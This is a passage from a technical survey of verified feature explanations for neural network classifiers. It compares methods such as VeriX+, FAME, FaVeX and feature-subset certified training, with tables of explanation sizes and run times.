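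VeriX+ also saves time within each query without changing the result. On a network with ten classes, proving that the prediction holds means comparing the predicted class with nine others. VeriX+ starts with the class that has the second-highest score, since it is the most likely to overtake the predicted class, and stops at the first comparison it cannot prove.

### What each technique contributes

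Wu and colleagues tested the combinations on the first 100 test images of each data set, leaving out images on which the prediction was robust with every pixel free. The networks for digits (MNIST), traffic signs (GTSRB) and small photographs (CIFAR-10) have only 20 ReLU units each. FC means fully connected and CNN means convolutional. The table also includes two transformers. TaxiNet steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images, and the IMDB network classifies film reviews.

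| Network | VeriX: size | VeriX: time | VeriX's order, binary search: time | VeriX+, binary search: size | VeriX+, binary search: time | VeriX+, QuickXplain: size | VeriX+, QuickXplain: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-FC | 186.7 | 92.3 s | 29.6 s | 179.5 | 28.4 s | 179.0 | 32.2 s |
| MNIST-CNN | 105.7 | 439.2 s | 46.3 s | 100.8 | 42.0 s | 100.6 | 47.4 s |
| GTSRB-FC | 529.4 | 614.9 s | 233.8 s | 333.6 | 149.7 s | 333.4 | 196.1 s |
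| GTSRB-CNN | 569.0 | 1,897.6 s | 394.0 s | 355.8 | 251.0 s | 355.3 | 330.1 s |
| CIFAR10-FC | 588.9 | 438.0 s | 292.2 s | 465.8 | 238.8 s | 465.7 | 316.9 s |
| CIFAR10-CNN | 664.8 | 1,617.0 s | 448.2 s | 553.5 | 371.1 s | 552.8 | 482.2 s |
| TaxiNet | 150.2 | 749.2 s | 661.6 s | 91.2 | 377.5 s | 91.0 | 404.6 s |
| IMDB | 20.0 | 161.2 s | 30.6 s | 15.0 | 37.3 s | 15.0 | 42.3 s |

Most of the reduction in explanation size comes from the feature order. It made explanations of traffic signs 37% smaller but barely changed those of digits, perhaps because the digit explanations were already close to the smallest possible. Binary search accounts for most of the reduction in time, but class ranking alone also cut the time on GTSRB-CNN from 1,898 to 1,313 seconds.

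QuickXplain helps mainly when the feature order is poor. With VeriX's order on GTSRB-CNN, it reduced the average explanation from 569 to 506 pixels. With VeriX+'s order, it reduced the average by only half a pixel and took 79 seconds longer than binary search.

The average explanation length of 15 tokens (words or parts of words) does not describe reviews in general. To focus on harder problems, Wu and colleagues used only reviews longer than 500 tokens, but they also dropped every review whose explanation had 50 or more tokens.

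They also counted queries against two earlier methods. On GTSRB-CNN, a 2024 search by Izza and colleagues used 4,040 queries per image, almost four times the number of pixels, because it starts again from the beginning whenever it finds a feature to keep. The QuickXplain variant in VeriX+ used 559. Part of this difference may come from the feature order, since the older search used one like VeriX's. The QuickXplain adaptation by Huang and Marques-Silva is a fairer comparison because it was run with the same bound-based order as VeriX+. It used 833 queries to produce explanations of the same average size. VeriX+ needs fewer because it doesn't retest a single feature that has already failed.

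### Explanation size as a warning sign

Explanations tend to be larger for incorrect predictions than for correct ones. On MNIST-FC, they averaged 399 pixels for incorrect predictions and 177 for correct ones. A likely reason is that incorrect predictions often have small margins, so fewer pixels can vary without changing the prediction.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, an earlier version of the VeriX+ work, tried to use explanation size to flag errors. For each of two data sets, they collected 500 correct and 500 incorrect predictions and trained a simple classifier on 700 of them, using the explanation's size and the network's confidence. On the remaining 300, the classifier could tell whether a prediction was correct 82% of the time for digits and 73% for traffic signs, compared with about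 50% for guessing. Because the classifier used both size and confidence, these results do not show how much size adds.

Explanation size also helps to detect inputs unlike the training data. Wu and colleagues gave a digit-classifying network cropped greyscale versions of photographs and traffic signs, and ranked these and the digits by explanation size. They measured the ranking by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input ranks above a randomly chosen digit. The AUROC was 93% for the photographs and 98% for the traffic signs, better than ranking by the network's confidence.

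This is a fairly easy test, since photographs look nothing like handwritten digits, and Wu and colleagues do not claim to match the best detection methods. The signal is also slow to compute, because an explanation for this network takes about 42 seconds, while the confidence needs no extra computation after the prediction.

### Why harmless features cannot always vary together

VeriX+ still works through an ordered list. Testing every feature by itself, all in parallel, and freeing each one that passes would be simpler but unsound. In the running example, each feature passes by itself, with minimum margins of 0.5, 1.5 and 1.5, yet the input (1, 0, 1) changes the prediction. The margin starts at 2.5, and x1 can lower it by 2 and x3 by 1, so it stays positive after either change but not both.

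An algorithm can safely fix features in parallel, because a counterexample that rules out freeing one feature stays in the box as the algorithm frees others. It can therefore attack all the remaining features at once and fix each one for which an attack succeeds.

Freeing several features together requires knowing how much each one can reduce the margin. The linear functions that CROWN computes as intermediate results provide this information, while a yes-or-no answer for each feature does not.

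### A certificate for a whole batch

*FAME* builds its method on these functions. CROWN first runs with every feature free. For each other class i, it returns a linear function below the margin over that class:

margin over i ≥ aᵢ·x′ + cᵢ

At the example x, this function has the value Bᵢ = aᵢ·x + cᵢ, which serves as the capacity for class i. Feature j can lower the function by at most ε|aᵢⱼ|, its contribution. If only the features in a set A vary, then

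margin over i ≥ Bᵢ − Σ ε|aᵢⱼ|, summed over the features j in A

If the right-hand side is positive for every class i, the algorithm can free all of A at once. *FAME* calls this test an abstract batch certificate and writes it with the signs reversed. The test is sound because the linear bound holds throughout the box, including where many features change together. One run of CROWN therefore covers every possible batch, and the algorithm doesn't need to order the features.

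For the running example with all three features free, CROWN's function is 0.5 − x1 − x3. The capacity is 0.5, and the contributions of x1, x2 and x3 are 1, 0 and 1. The certificate frees x2 but not x1 or x3, whose contributions each exceed the capacity. Freeing x3 along with x2 would also be harmless, but the certificate doesn't show this because CROWN computed the function for a box in which x1 also varies.

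### Choosing the largest batch

Finding the largest batch that fits is a knapsack problem, in which the features are the items and their contributions are the weights. With one other class, taking the features with the smallest contributions until the capacity runs out solves it. With several other classes, the problem is NP-hard, because each feature has a separate weight for each of them and the batch must respect all the capacities.

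A mixed-integer solver can find the best batch for problems of moderate size. For larger ones, *FAME* uses a greedy rule. For each feature, it divides the contributions by the capacities and notes the largest share, then picks the feature for which that share is smallest. The appendix illustrates this with two other classes:

| Feature | Contribution for class 1 (capacity 10) | Contribution for class 2 (capacity 20) | Largest share |
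|---|---|---|---|
| j1 | 2 | 8 | 0.4 |
| j2 | 7 | 4 | 0.7 |
| j3 | 3 | 3 | 0.3 |

The rule picks j3 and then j1, which brings the totals to 5 and 11. Adding j2 would raise the total for class 1 to 12, so j2 stays out. The greedy batch is as large as possible here, but not always. Suppose both capacities are 10, and three features contribute (5, 5), (6, 0) and (0, 6). The rule picks the feature with (5, 5) and then has no room for another, although the other two would fit together.

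### Limiting how many features vary

When every feature varies, the box can be so large that the capacity is negative, and then the certificate cannot free any of them. This happens in the running example if the constant in A's score falls from 3.5 to 2.9. CROWN's function becomes −0.1 − x1 − x3, so even x2, with a contribution of 0, fails the test, although the true margin at the example is 1.9.

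*FAME* avoids this by letting at most m features differ from their original values, without deciding in advance which ones. When bounding a unit in the first layer, CROWN then adds only the m largest effects instead of all of them. With m = 1, the inputs to the first two units lie in [−1, 1] instead of [−2, 2], and CROWN's function rises to 0.9 − x1 − x3. The certificate can now free x2.

A small m gives tight bounds but allows only small batches, so the algorithm tries many values:

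1. For each m from 1 to the number of features still fixed, compute the bounds and choose a batch with the greedy rule.
2. Free the largest batch found.
3. Repeat with new bounds, which let every freed feature vary along with at most m others. Stop when no value of m gives a batch.
4. Test the remaining features individually with CROWN.

With the constant back at 3.5, the first round frees x2. In the next round, x2 and one other feature may vary, so the first two units again have inputs in [−2, 2]. The capacity is 0.5 and x1 and x3 still contribute 1 each, so neither can be freed and the rounds end. The individual tests then check x3 with x1 fixed. CROWN's lower limit is 0.5, so x3 can vary too. Freeing x1 as well gives a lower limit of −1.5, so x1 stays fixed. The explanation is {x1}, which is minimal. The individual tests still use an order, but only for features that the batches leave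 over.

A bound computed for m varying features is sound only for a new batch of at most m features, and the sum must include the contributions of features freed in earlier rounds, because those features still vary. The printed pseudocode allows m + 1 features in a batch and starts each round's sum from zero. Anyone reimplementing the method should confirm each batch with an ordinary CROWN query.

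### How FAME compares with VeriX+

*FAME* tests the method on four of the VeriX+ networks, at ε = 0.05 for digits and 0.01 for traffic signs. In the tables, "exact" means that a mixed-integer solver chose the batches. The last column adds a run of VeriX+ with Marabou to make the explanation minimal. The average number of pixels in the explanation was:

| Network | VeriX+ alone | One round, exact | One round, greedy | Repeated, exact | Repeated, greedy | Repeated, greedy, then VeriX+ |
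|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-FC | 280.16 | 441.05 | 448.37 | 229.73 | 225.14 | 224.41 |
| MNIST-CNN | 159.78 | 181.24 | 190.29 | 124.90 | 122.09 | 113.53 |
| GTSRB-FC | 313.42 | 236.85 | 243.18 | 331.84 | 332.74 | 332.66 |
| GTSRB-CNN | 338.28 | 372.66 | 379.34 | 322.42 | 322.42 | 322.42 |

The average times, in seconds, were:

| Network | VeriX+ alone | One round, exact | One round, greedy | Repeated, exact | Repeated, greedy | Repeated, greedy, then VeriX+ |
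|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-FC | 13.87 | 4.40 | 0.35 | 14.30 | 8.78 | 13.72 |
| MNIST-CNN | 56.72 | 5.59 | 0.51 | 12.35 | 5.60 | 33.75 |
| GTSRB-FC | 56.18 | 9.68 | 0.97 | 12.28 | 5.26 | 9.26 |
| GTSRB-CNN | 185.03 | 12.45 | 1.35 | 17.63 | 7.42 | 138.12 |

The clearest gain is on GTSRB-CNN, where repeated greedy batches took 7.42 seconds and gave explanations of 322.42 pixels, while VeriX+ took 185.03 seconds and gave explanations of 338.28 pixels. An explanation not proved minimal can be smaller than a minimal one, because a prediction has many minimal explanations of different sizes.

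On GTSRB-FC, FAME's final explanations are 6% larger than those from VeriX+, though they took a sixth of the time. This contradicts the claim in *FAME* that its explanations are consistently smaller. In the same row, a single round left 243 pixels and repeated rounds left 333, which is odd because further rounds can only free more pixels. The averages may cover different images.

In one round, the greedy rule's explanations were at most about nine pixels larger than the exact solver's, and it took roughly a tenth of the time. With repeated rounds, the greedy rule gave slightly smaller explanations than the solver on both digit networks, perhaps because freeing the largest batch in one round is not always the best start for the next.

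The advantage on digits also depends on the baseline. Wu and colleagues reported explanations of 179.5 and 100.8 pixels for the same two digit networks at the same ε, while the VeriX+ runs in *FAME* gave 280.16 and 159.78. Wu and colleagues' figures are also smaller than the final ones from *FAME*. The two teams may have used different images, so only a test on a shared set could show which method gives smaller explanations of digits.

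### How far the result is from minimal

When the individual tests end, CROWN cannot free any of the remaining features one at a time. *FAME* calls these features an abstract minimal explanation. A stronger verifier might still free some of them, and an attack can give an upper limit on how many. The program frees each remaining feature in turn, along with those already freed, and searches for a counterexample. If it finds one, the feature has to stay. The other features might still be freed, so their number is the most the explanation could shrink by.

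| Network | Pixels left by repeated greedy batches | Candidates after the attack | Pixels that VeriX+ then removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-FC | 225.14 | 44.21 | 0.73 |
| MNIST-CNN | 122.09 | 104.09 | 8.56 |
| GTSRB-FC | 332.74 | 11.93 | 0.08 |
| GTSRB-CNN | 322.42 | 219.57 | 0.00 |

*FAME* reports the number of candidates as the distance to minimality, but this number is only a worst case. VeriX+ removed far fewer pixels, and on GTSRB-CNN it removed none and took another 131 seconds. For these small networks, CROWN had therefore already freed nearly all the pixels that the complete verifier could free.

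The candidate counts are high partly because the experiments used a weak attack, which takes a single step in the direction of the gradient's signs. In the running example, this attack would change only x3, as PGD does from the origin, and leave x1 as a candidate. The true distance is 0, because the counterexample (1, 0, 1) shows that x1 has to stay. An attack with several steps and random starting points would probably leave fewer candidates.

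### A deeper network

*FAME* also covers ResNet-2B, a residual network with five convolutional layers from the verification competition. The network classifies CIFAR-10 photographs, and its developers trained it to resist attacks at radius 2/255, the same radius used in the test. Freeing a pixel means letting all three of its colour values vary, so each image has 1,024 features. VeriX+ with Marabou ran out of time or memory on this network.

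On 100 images, a single round of greedy batches freed an average of only 5.53 pixels in 51 seconds, because CROWN's bounds were too loose when every pixel could vary. Repeating the rounds with a limit on the number of varying pixels tightened the bounds and freed an average of 476.38 pixels, but took about 32 minutes per image on a data-centre GPU.

For the full procedure, which adds final safety checks and individual tests, the reported average falls to 240.84 freed pixels. Individual tests can only free more pixels, so either some of the earlier batches failed the safety checks or the two averages cover different images. The lower figure is safer to rely on, and it leaves explanations of about 783 pixels, or three quarters of the image. Many of those pixels may remain only because the bounds are loose at this depth, and *FAME* suggests replacing CROWN with α-CROWN to free more of them.

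## Handling features that the bounds cannot decide

When CROWN returns "unknown" for a feature, as it did for x2 in the running example, the deletion algorithm keeps that feature in the explanation. Two better options are to pass the query to an exact solver, which may take a long time, or to show the user which features are undecided.

### Using intervals to avoid solver calls

In the method of Ignatiev and colleagues, a mixed-integer solver answers every query, and free features may take any value in their domains. Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, run IBP before each solver call. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class is above the highest possible score of every other class, the algorithm frees the feature and skips the solver. Otherwise, it uses the IBP limits to simplify the problem it gives the solver:

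- If a unit's input is always positive, the equation h = z replaces its inequalities and its 0-or-1 state variable.
- If a unit's input is never positive, h = 0 replaces them.
- Any other unit keeps its state variable but may get tighter limits l and u.

The program also has exact limits for every neuron, which it computed once after training with all features free. IBP can still improve on them, because most features are fixed in any one query. The program uses the tighter limit for each neuron and discards the IBP limits before testing the next feature.

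In the running example with the order x1, x2, x3, IBP gives a lower limit of 0.5 when only x1 is free, so this query does not need the solver. When x1 and x2 are both free, the IBP limit is −1.5, so the solver is needed. The third unit is always active, which leaves only two of the three state variables. The solver proves this query, then finds a counterexample when x3 is also free. The explanation is therefore {x3}, which is minimal.

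The method always returns the same explanations as the solver alone, so only the time differs. The table gives total times for eight of the 14 networks tested, each over 15 to 180 examples depending on the data set.

| Data set | Features | Layers × neurons per layer | Solver only | IBP first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4 | 6 × 6 | 1.3 s | 1.8 s |
| Wine | 13 | 6 × 8 | 4.8 s | 5.7 s |
| Sonar | 60 | 6 × 8 | 16.5 s | 31.8 s |
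| Sonar | 60 | 8 × 12 | 160.8 s | 58.5 s |
| Digits | 64 | 3 × 8 | 186.6 s | 189.1 s |
| Digits | 64 | 6 × 12 | 3,505.4 s | 375.8 s |
| MNIST | 784 | 4 × 8 | 1,455.6 s | 2,443.9 s |
| MNIST | 784 | 6 × 8 | 9,170.6 s | 2,513.2 s |

The largest saving was 89%, on the Digits network with six layers of 12 neurons. But eight of the 14 networks took longer than before, because computing the bounds and rewriting the constraints added more time than the solver saved. These were the smaller networks for each data set, on which the solver was already fast.

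IBP removed between 32% and 68% of the state variables, whereas the limits computed after training had removed at most 23%. Gomes and colleagues also report that solver time on the largest MNIST network fell from 9,152 seconds to 0.13. This figure is hard to interpret because the reported solver time is almost the same for every network on a given data set. The reported time may not include every solver call, so the total times are a safer guide.

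Computing tighter bounds with IBP could probably avoid more solver calls. In a small example from Gomes and colleagues, the intervals for the two scores are [1.1, 1.7] and [0.4, 1.0], which guarantees a margin of only 0.1. Merging the subtraction of the two scores into the last layer, as Gowal and colleagues do, raises the guaranteed margin to 0.4.

Splitting the inputs can also make the solver's problem easier. *Slice and Explain* (Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) cuts a feature's domain in half and simplifies the network separately for each half. In the running example, cutting both x1 and x2 at 0 would leave one unstable unit in each of the four pieces, instead of two in the whole box. But each piece would still have two possible cases, making eight in total, compared with four in the original problem. This illustrates why slicing often slowed explanations down on small networks. On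 deeper networks, it reduced the running time by about 40% for some data sets.

### Explaining a smaller network first

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) reduces the work per query by verifying a smaller, abstract network. To build this network, the method computes an interval for every neuron, removes some of the neurons, and adds their intervals, multiplied by their outgoing weights, to the constants of the next layer. The abstract network therefore outputs a range for each score that always contains the original network's score. If a set of features is sufficient for the abstract network, it is also sufficient for the original.

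The reverse does not hold, so a failed query needs a second step. For each feature, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. Test on the abstract network whether the feature can vary along with those already freed. If so, free it.
2. If not, take the counterexample from the abstract network and run the original network on it. If the prediction changes, keep the feature.
3. If the prediction does not change, put some of the removed neurons back and try again.

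Suppose the abstract version of the running example replaces h2 by its interval. With x1 free, h2 lies in [0, 1], so the margin is at least 1.5 − h1, which is never below 0.5, and so the algorithm frees x1. With x1 and x2 free, h2 lies in [0, 2] and the lower bound becomes 0.5 − h1, which is −1.5 at x1 = x2 = 1. The original network has a margin of 0.5 at that point, so it is not a real counterexample. The algorithm restores h2, and an exact verifier can then prove the query.

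In the experiments, the abstract network starts with 10% of the neurons and grows in steps of 10 percentage points. Once the algorithm moves to a larger network, it doesn't go back to a smaller one, because later queries free more features and are harder to prove. A query on the traffic-sign network took 1.9 seconds on average with 10% of the neurons and 15.7 seconds with 90%.

The table compares this method with the ordinary deletion algorithm on the original network. The radius was 0.01 for the digits and traffic signs and 0.001 for the CIFAR-10 photographs. The last two columns show the average explanation size when both methods had to stop at a time limit of 100, 1,000 or 10,000 seconds.

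| Images | Time, original network | Time, abstraction | Pixels at the limit, original network | Pixels at the limit, abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 208 s | 122 s | 408.7 | 204.4 |
| Photographs | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 448.7 | 308.2 |
| Traffic signs | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 502.4 | 230.6 |

Without a time limit, both methods reach the same explanation.

How much the method helps depends on the activation function. The digit and traffic-sign networks use sigmoid units, many of which saturate close to 1. These saturated units have narrow intervals, so removing them loses little precision. On a ReLU version of the digit network with a 20-second limit, abstraction made the explanations only 13% smaller, compared with 50% in the table. Bassan and colleagues expect larger benefits on larger networks, but the method saved 29%, 25% and 29% of the time on three CIFAR-10 networks of increasing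 size. The smallest abstract networks may contribute little in some cases. For the photographs, keeping 90% of the neurons throughout gave explanations of 310.6 pixels at the time limit, almost the same size as those from the full method.

If the verifier cannot settle a query even on the full original network, the feature is still undecided.

### Carrying conflicts from one query to the next

Computing an explanation takes many similar queries on the same network, and verifiers normally start each one from scratch. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) instead reuses information from branch and bound. When the verifier proves that a combination of ReLU states contains no counterexample, it records that combination as a conflict. In later queries, a fast solver for true/false formulas checks the conflicts so that the verifier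 can skip those combinations.

The verifier can safely reuse a conflict only if the new box lies inside the old one. In the running example with all three features free, the margin is at least 1.5 when the first two units are both inactive, so that case contains no counterexample. This remains true when x3 is fixed at 0 again, so the verifier can skip the case. Reusing conflicts from a smaller box in a larger one is unsound. With x3 fixed at 0, no combination of unit states contains a counterexample, but (1, 0, 1) is a counterexample once x3 can vary.

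An explanation algorithm can therefore reuse conflicts only after a batch of features fails. The next query then frees only part of that batch, so the box shrinks and the conflicts still hold. When a batch succeeds, its features stay free and the algorithm adds others, so the box grows and the conflicts no longer apply.

Elsaleh and colleagues tested the method on a traffic-sign network, with free pixels allowed to take any value. Only 70 of 1,000 images produced conflicts that later queries could use. On those 70, reusing conflicts reduced the average explanation found within the time budget from 848.5 to 844.2 pixels. The verifier recorded about 92 conflicts per image, but they ruled out a case or fixed a unit's state only 2.3 times on average. Reusing conflicts gave no advantage in the first 20 seconds.

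The paper's headline speed-up of 1.9 times comes from a different task, verifying a spacecraft docking controller by repeatedly splitting its input box. In that task, every new box lies inside the previous one, so all the conflicts carry over.

### Reporting which features are unknown

Exact methods become impractical on large networks, where many queries run out of time. De Palma and colleagues therefore propose verifier-optimal explanations, which include the verifier's failures in the result. They sort the features into three sets:

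- The invariant features can all vary together, and the verifier has proved it.
- The unknown features are those for which the verifier found neither a proof nor a counterexample.
- The counterfactual features are those for which it found a counterexample.

Together, the unknown and counterfactual features form a sufficient explanation.

The procedure differs from the ordinary deletion algorithm in one respect. An unknown feature stays free in later queries instead of returning to its original value. In the running example with the order x1, x2, x3, CROWN combined with an attack gives:

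| Features allowed to vary | CROWN's lower limit | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.5 | not needed | x1 is invariant |
| x1, x2 | −0.5 | finds nothing | x2 is unknown |
| x1, x2, x3 | −1.5 | finds (1, 0, 1) | x3 is counterfactual |

The explanation is still {x2, x3}, but the user can now see that only x3 has a counterexample behind it.

Leaving the unknown features free makes counterexamples easier to find, because the box keeps growing until it contains some that an attack can find. If the verifier reset these features to their original values, each query would add just one feature to a box already proved safe. Changing one more pixel by a small amount rarely changes a robust network's prediction, so the attack would find nothing. The proof would also fail, and the verifier could use its whole time limit on one pixel after another.

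### What the labels guarantee

The counterfactual features form a sufficient explanation by themselves exactly when the prediction holds as all the invariant and unknown features vary together. That explanation is also minimal, because freeing any of its features as well allows a counterexample. In the running example, the prediction holds with x1 and x2 free, so {x3} is a minimal explanation, although CROWN cannot prove it. A user with more time could check the condition with a single query to a stronger verifier.

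If the query is false, some of the counterfactual features may be unnecessary. De Palma and colleagues give an example of this with a small network for nine-feature breast cancer data. In both procedures, the first five features are invariant, the sixth has a counterexample, and the verifier runs out of time on the seventh. The ordinary algorithm then fixes the seventh, proves that the eighth can vary, and runs out of time on the ninth, so its explanation has three features. The new procedure leaves the seventh free and finds counterexamples for both the eighth and the ninth, so its explanation has four.

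The eighth feature is therefore labelled "counterfactual" even though the verifier can prove that it may vary together with the first five. This conflicts with the formal definition, which requires that the verifier cannot free any single feature of the explanation. Retesting the counterfactual features with the unknown ones fixed would catch such cases but would require more queries.

If a complete verifier finishes every query, no features remain unknown and the result is an ordinary minimal explanation. In practice, the labels depend on the verifier, its time limit and the speed of the computer.

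### How FaVeX saves time

De Palma and colleagues' algorithm, FaVeX, can compute both ordinary and verifier-optimal explanations. It adds three techniques to the binary search used in VeriX+.

The first is a fallback to testing features one at a time. FaVeX gives each batch a tenth of the usual time limit, and as soon as a single feature fails, it tests all the remaining features individually. It tests the features most likely to be invariant first, so after the first failure there are probably few long runs of invariant features left to batch.

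FaVeX also reuses splits by saving the list of cases that branch and bound ends with and starting the next query from them. For the running example with x1 and x2 free, it might save the three cases from the earlier proof, which differ in the signs of x1 + x2 and x1 − x2. When x3 varies too, FaVeX computes new bounds for each case. Unlike reusing learned conflicts, this is sound for a larger box, because FaVeX reuses only the way the query was divided and not the earlier conclusions. FaVeX discards the list if it becomes too long, and usually after a timeout.

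The third technique is a restricted attack. It starts from the point where the previous search ended, which is often close to a change of prediction, and varies only the newly added features, whereas an ordinary attack searches over every free feature. In the running example, a search over x1 and x2 could end at (1, 0, 0), where the margin is 0.5. Varying only x3 from there leads to the counterexample (1, 0, 1). When a quick ordinary attack has failed, FaVeX runs 128 restricted searches in parallel, each with ten PGD steps.

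### Results on small networks

The first tests measured the time to compute ordinary explanations on networks with two hidden layers of 10 or 50 units. All the methods used the same verifier, OVAL, which combines α,β-CROWN with branch and bound. The times are averages over the first 100 test images. Each column from the third onwards adds one technique to those used in the previous column.

| Units per layer, images | One at a time | Binary search | With reused splits | With restricted attack | With fallback (FaVeX) |
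|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, digits | 182.6 s | 65.2 s | – | 26.0 s | 21.2 s |
| 10, traffic signs | 518.3 s | 345.5 s | – | 56.3 s | 26.1 s |
| 50, digits | 243.4 s | 146.5 s | – | 58.3 s | 48.2 s |
| 50, traffic signs | 688.2 s | 476.6 s | 275.5 s | 55.4 s | 30.5 s |
| 50, photographs | 468.2 s | 197.6 s | 110.9 s | 25.1 s | 13.9 s |

FaVeX was about three times as fast as binary search on digits and 13 to 16 times as fast on the other images, and its explanations were the same size. Much of the gain comes from the restricted attack, which cut the time by a factor of four to five on the two networks where the table shows its effect separately. A dash in the table means that a mixed-integer solver handled the queries before any splitting, so there were no splits to reuse.

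### Results on large networks

The larger networks, CNN-3 and CNN-7, are convolutional, with about 25,000 and 230,000 ReLU units. Certified training had made both robust at ε = 0.2 for digits and 2/255 for photographs, but the explanations used larger radii. FaVeX computed all the explanations, with a limit of 60 seconds per verifier query.

| Network, images, ε | Definition | Features in the explanation | Counterfactual | Unknown | Time |
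|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-3, digits, 0.25 | ordinary | 247.8 | 0 | 247.8 | 2,690 s |
| CNN-3, digits, 0.25 | verifier-optimal | 254.7 | 160.3 | 94.4 | 613 s |
| CNN-3, photographs, 8/255 | ordinary | 461.0 | 0 | 461.0 | 8,984 s |
| CNN-3, photographs, 8/255 | verifier-optimal | 462.1 | 210.4 | 251.7 | 1,151 s |
| CNN-7, digits, 0.25 | ordinary | 452.0 | 0 | 452.0 | 14,318 s |
| CNN-7, digits, 0.25 | verifier-optimal | 456.7 | 207.3 | 249.3 | 4,447 s |
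| CNN-7, photographs, 16/255 | ordinary | 730.7 | 0 | 730.7 | 25,487 s |
| CNN-7, photographs, 16/255 | verifier-optimal | 733.3 | 467.0 | 266.3 | 6,533 s |

Under the ordinary definition, the verifier found no counterexamples, even after seven hours per photograph on CNN-7. Leaving the unknown features free made the explanations at most 3% larger, took between an eighth and a third of the time, and produced hundreds of counterexamples per image. For one test digit, De Palma and colleagues show that the counterfactual pixels cover a small area where the image could turn into another digit, while the ordinary explanation covers much of the image. They did not test whether users find the labels helpful.

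These averages cover only the first 10 test images for CNN-3 and the first three for CNN-7, so small changes can have a noticeable effect. For digits on CNN-7, the average number of counterfactual pixels was 207 when De Palma and colleagues let FaVeX save up to 25 cases, 186 with up to 500, and 207 with no limit.

The techniques that worked on small networks helped less here. The table gives the times for verifier-optimal explanations.

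| Network, images | One at a time | Binary search | With reused splits | With restricted attack | With fallback (FaVeX) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-3, digits | 1,165 s | 1,027 s | 1,041 s | 728 s | 613 s |
| CNN-3, photographs | 1,288 s | 1,367 s | 1,374 s | 1,334 s | 1,151 s |
| CNN-7, digits | 7,980 s | 9,165 s | 9,116 s | 5,407 s | 4,447 s |
| CNN-7, photographs | 6,869 s | 8,284 s | 8,231 s | 8,305 s | 6,533 s |

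The explanations are large, so binary search was slower than testing features one at a time in three of the four cases. Reusing splits changed the time by less than 2%. De Palma and colleagues suggest that with so many ReLU units, a split that helps one query is unlikely to help the next. Saving every case increased the time, from 613 to 786 seconds for digits on CNN-3.

The restricted attack helped on digits, where it also raised the number of counterfactual pixels (from 151 to 196 on CNN-7), but it made little difference on photographs. Only the fallback saved time in all four cases, by 14% to 21%. Overall, FaVeX was just 5% faster than testing pixels one at a time for photographs on CNN-7.

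### How the order affects the result

The table adds the remaining networks from De Palma and colleagues' comparison of feature orders. It gives the average number of features in the explanation, which for CNN-3 and CNN-7 includes both unknown and counterfactual features. The last two columns use lower bounds on the margin.

| Network, images | VeriX | VeriX+ | Margin, α-CROWN | Margin, IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
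| 10 units per layer, digits | 91.3 | 72.1 | 79.9 | 70.9 |
| 10 units per layer, traffic signs | 737.0 | 357.3 | 352.3 | 355.5 |
| 50 units per layer, photographs | 310.6 | 222.7 | 204.2 | 221.0 |
| CNN-3, digits | 282.8 | 247.4 | 289.9 | 254.7 |
| CNN-3, photographs | 765.5 | 468.9 | 462.1 | 466.4 |
| CNN-7, digits | 547.0 | 429.3 | 552.3 | 456.7 |
| CNN-7, photographs | 945.0 | 735.7 | 733.3 | 729.3 |

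On traffic signs and photographs, any order based on bounds is much better than VeriX's, and the choice of bound matters little. On digits, the order from α-CROWN is no better than VeriX's for the two convolutional networks. Because IBP also takes the least computation, it is a reasonable default for ordering.

The order in which pixels are processed affects their labels more than the size of the explanation. For photographs on CNN-3, the α-CROWN order gave 210 counterfactual and 252 unknown pixels, while the VeriX+ order gave 262 and 207, so the total sizes were within 2%. An unknown pixel may therefore be as important as a counterfactual one but have come earlier in the order, when the box was still too small for the attack to find a counterexample.

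## Training or designing a network so that it can be explained

Certified training tightens a network's bounds, so it should also let a verifier free more features. But it can make a prediction hold with every feature free, which leaves the explanation empty. De Palma and colleagues avoided this by explaining certifiably trained networks at larger radii than those used in training. Other options are to make a network robust to changes in only some features, or to choose an architecture that makes explanations easy to compute.

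### Checking that an explanation is not trivial

*Over-Approximating Neural Networks for Verification, Robustness, and Explainability* (Durand, 2025) counts an image as explainable if CROWN frees at least one pixel and an attack on all the pixels together changes the prediction. A successful attack proves that the explanation cannot be empty. Without one, CROWN may have freed many pixels only because the whole prediction is robust.

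Shrinking ε does not help by this measure. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training, CROWN freed an average of 210 of the 1,024 pixels at ε = 1/255, and 174 of 300 images were explainable. At ε = 0.25/255, it freed an average of 747 pixels, but only 40 of the 300 images were explainable.

### Robustness to changes in some features

Durand's method, Feature Subset Certified Training (FSCT), computes the training loss over a box in which only some pixels vary:

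1. After a few epochs, compute the gradient of the correct label's score with respect to each pixel of each training image.
2. Let the pixels with the smallest gradients vary by ε, and fix the others. The share that varies is a setting, 5% or 20% in the experiments.
3. Keep this choice for the rest of training. Compute both the attack and the IBP limits over the smaller box, and combine them in the CC-IBP loss.

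At the origin of the running example, the gradient is 0 for x1 and x2 and −1 for x3, so FSCT would let x1 and x2 vary. This gives the IBP loss from the earlier training example, where one step cut the weight w of x2 from 1 to about 0.18. CROWN's lower limit with x1 and x2 free is then 0.5 − w, or about 0.32. The deletion algorithm can now free both features and return {x3} instead of {x2, x3}. The input (1, 0, 1) still changes the prediction, so the explanation is not empty. Training with all three features free would also shrink the weight of x3 and could make the whole box robust.

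The table compares FSCT with CC-IBP at small radii, on CIFAR-10 and on TinyImageNet, whose images have 4,096 pixels. PGD stands for adversarial training.

| Images, ε for explanations | Training, radius | Accuracy | Explainable images | Pixels freed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | ordinary | 90.3% | 99.7% | 20 |
| | PGD, 4/255 | 82.7% | 40.0% | 234 |
| | CC-IBP, 0.25/255 | 88.1% | 85.7% | 241 |
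| | CC-IBP, 0.5/255 | 87.2% | 74.7% | 326 |
| | FSCT, 2/255 | 88.9% | 98.0% | 140 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ordinary | 90.3% | 97.7% | 7 |
| | CC-IBP, 0.5/255 | 87.2% | 99.7% | 134 |
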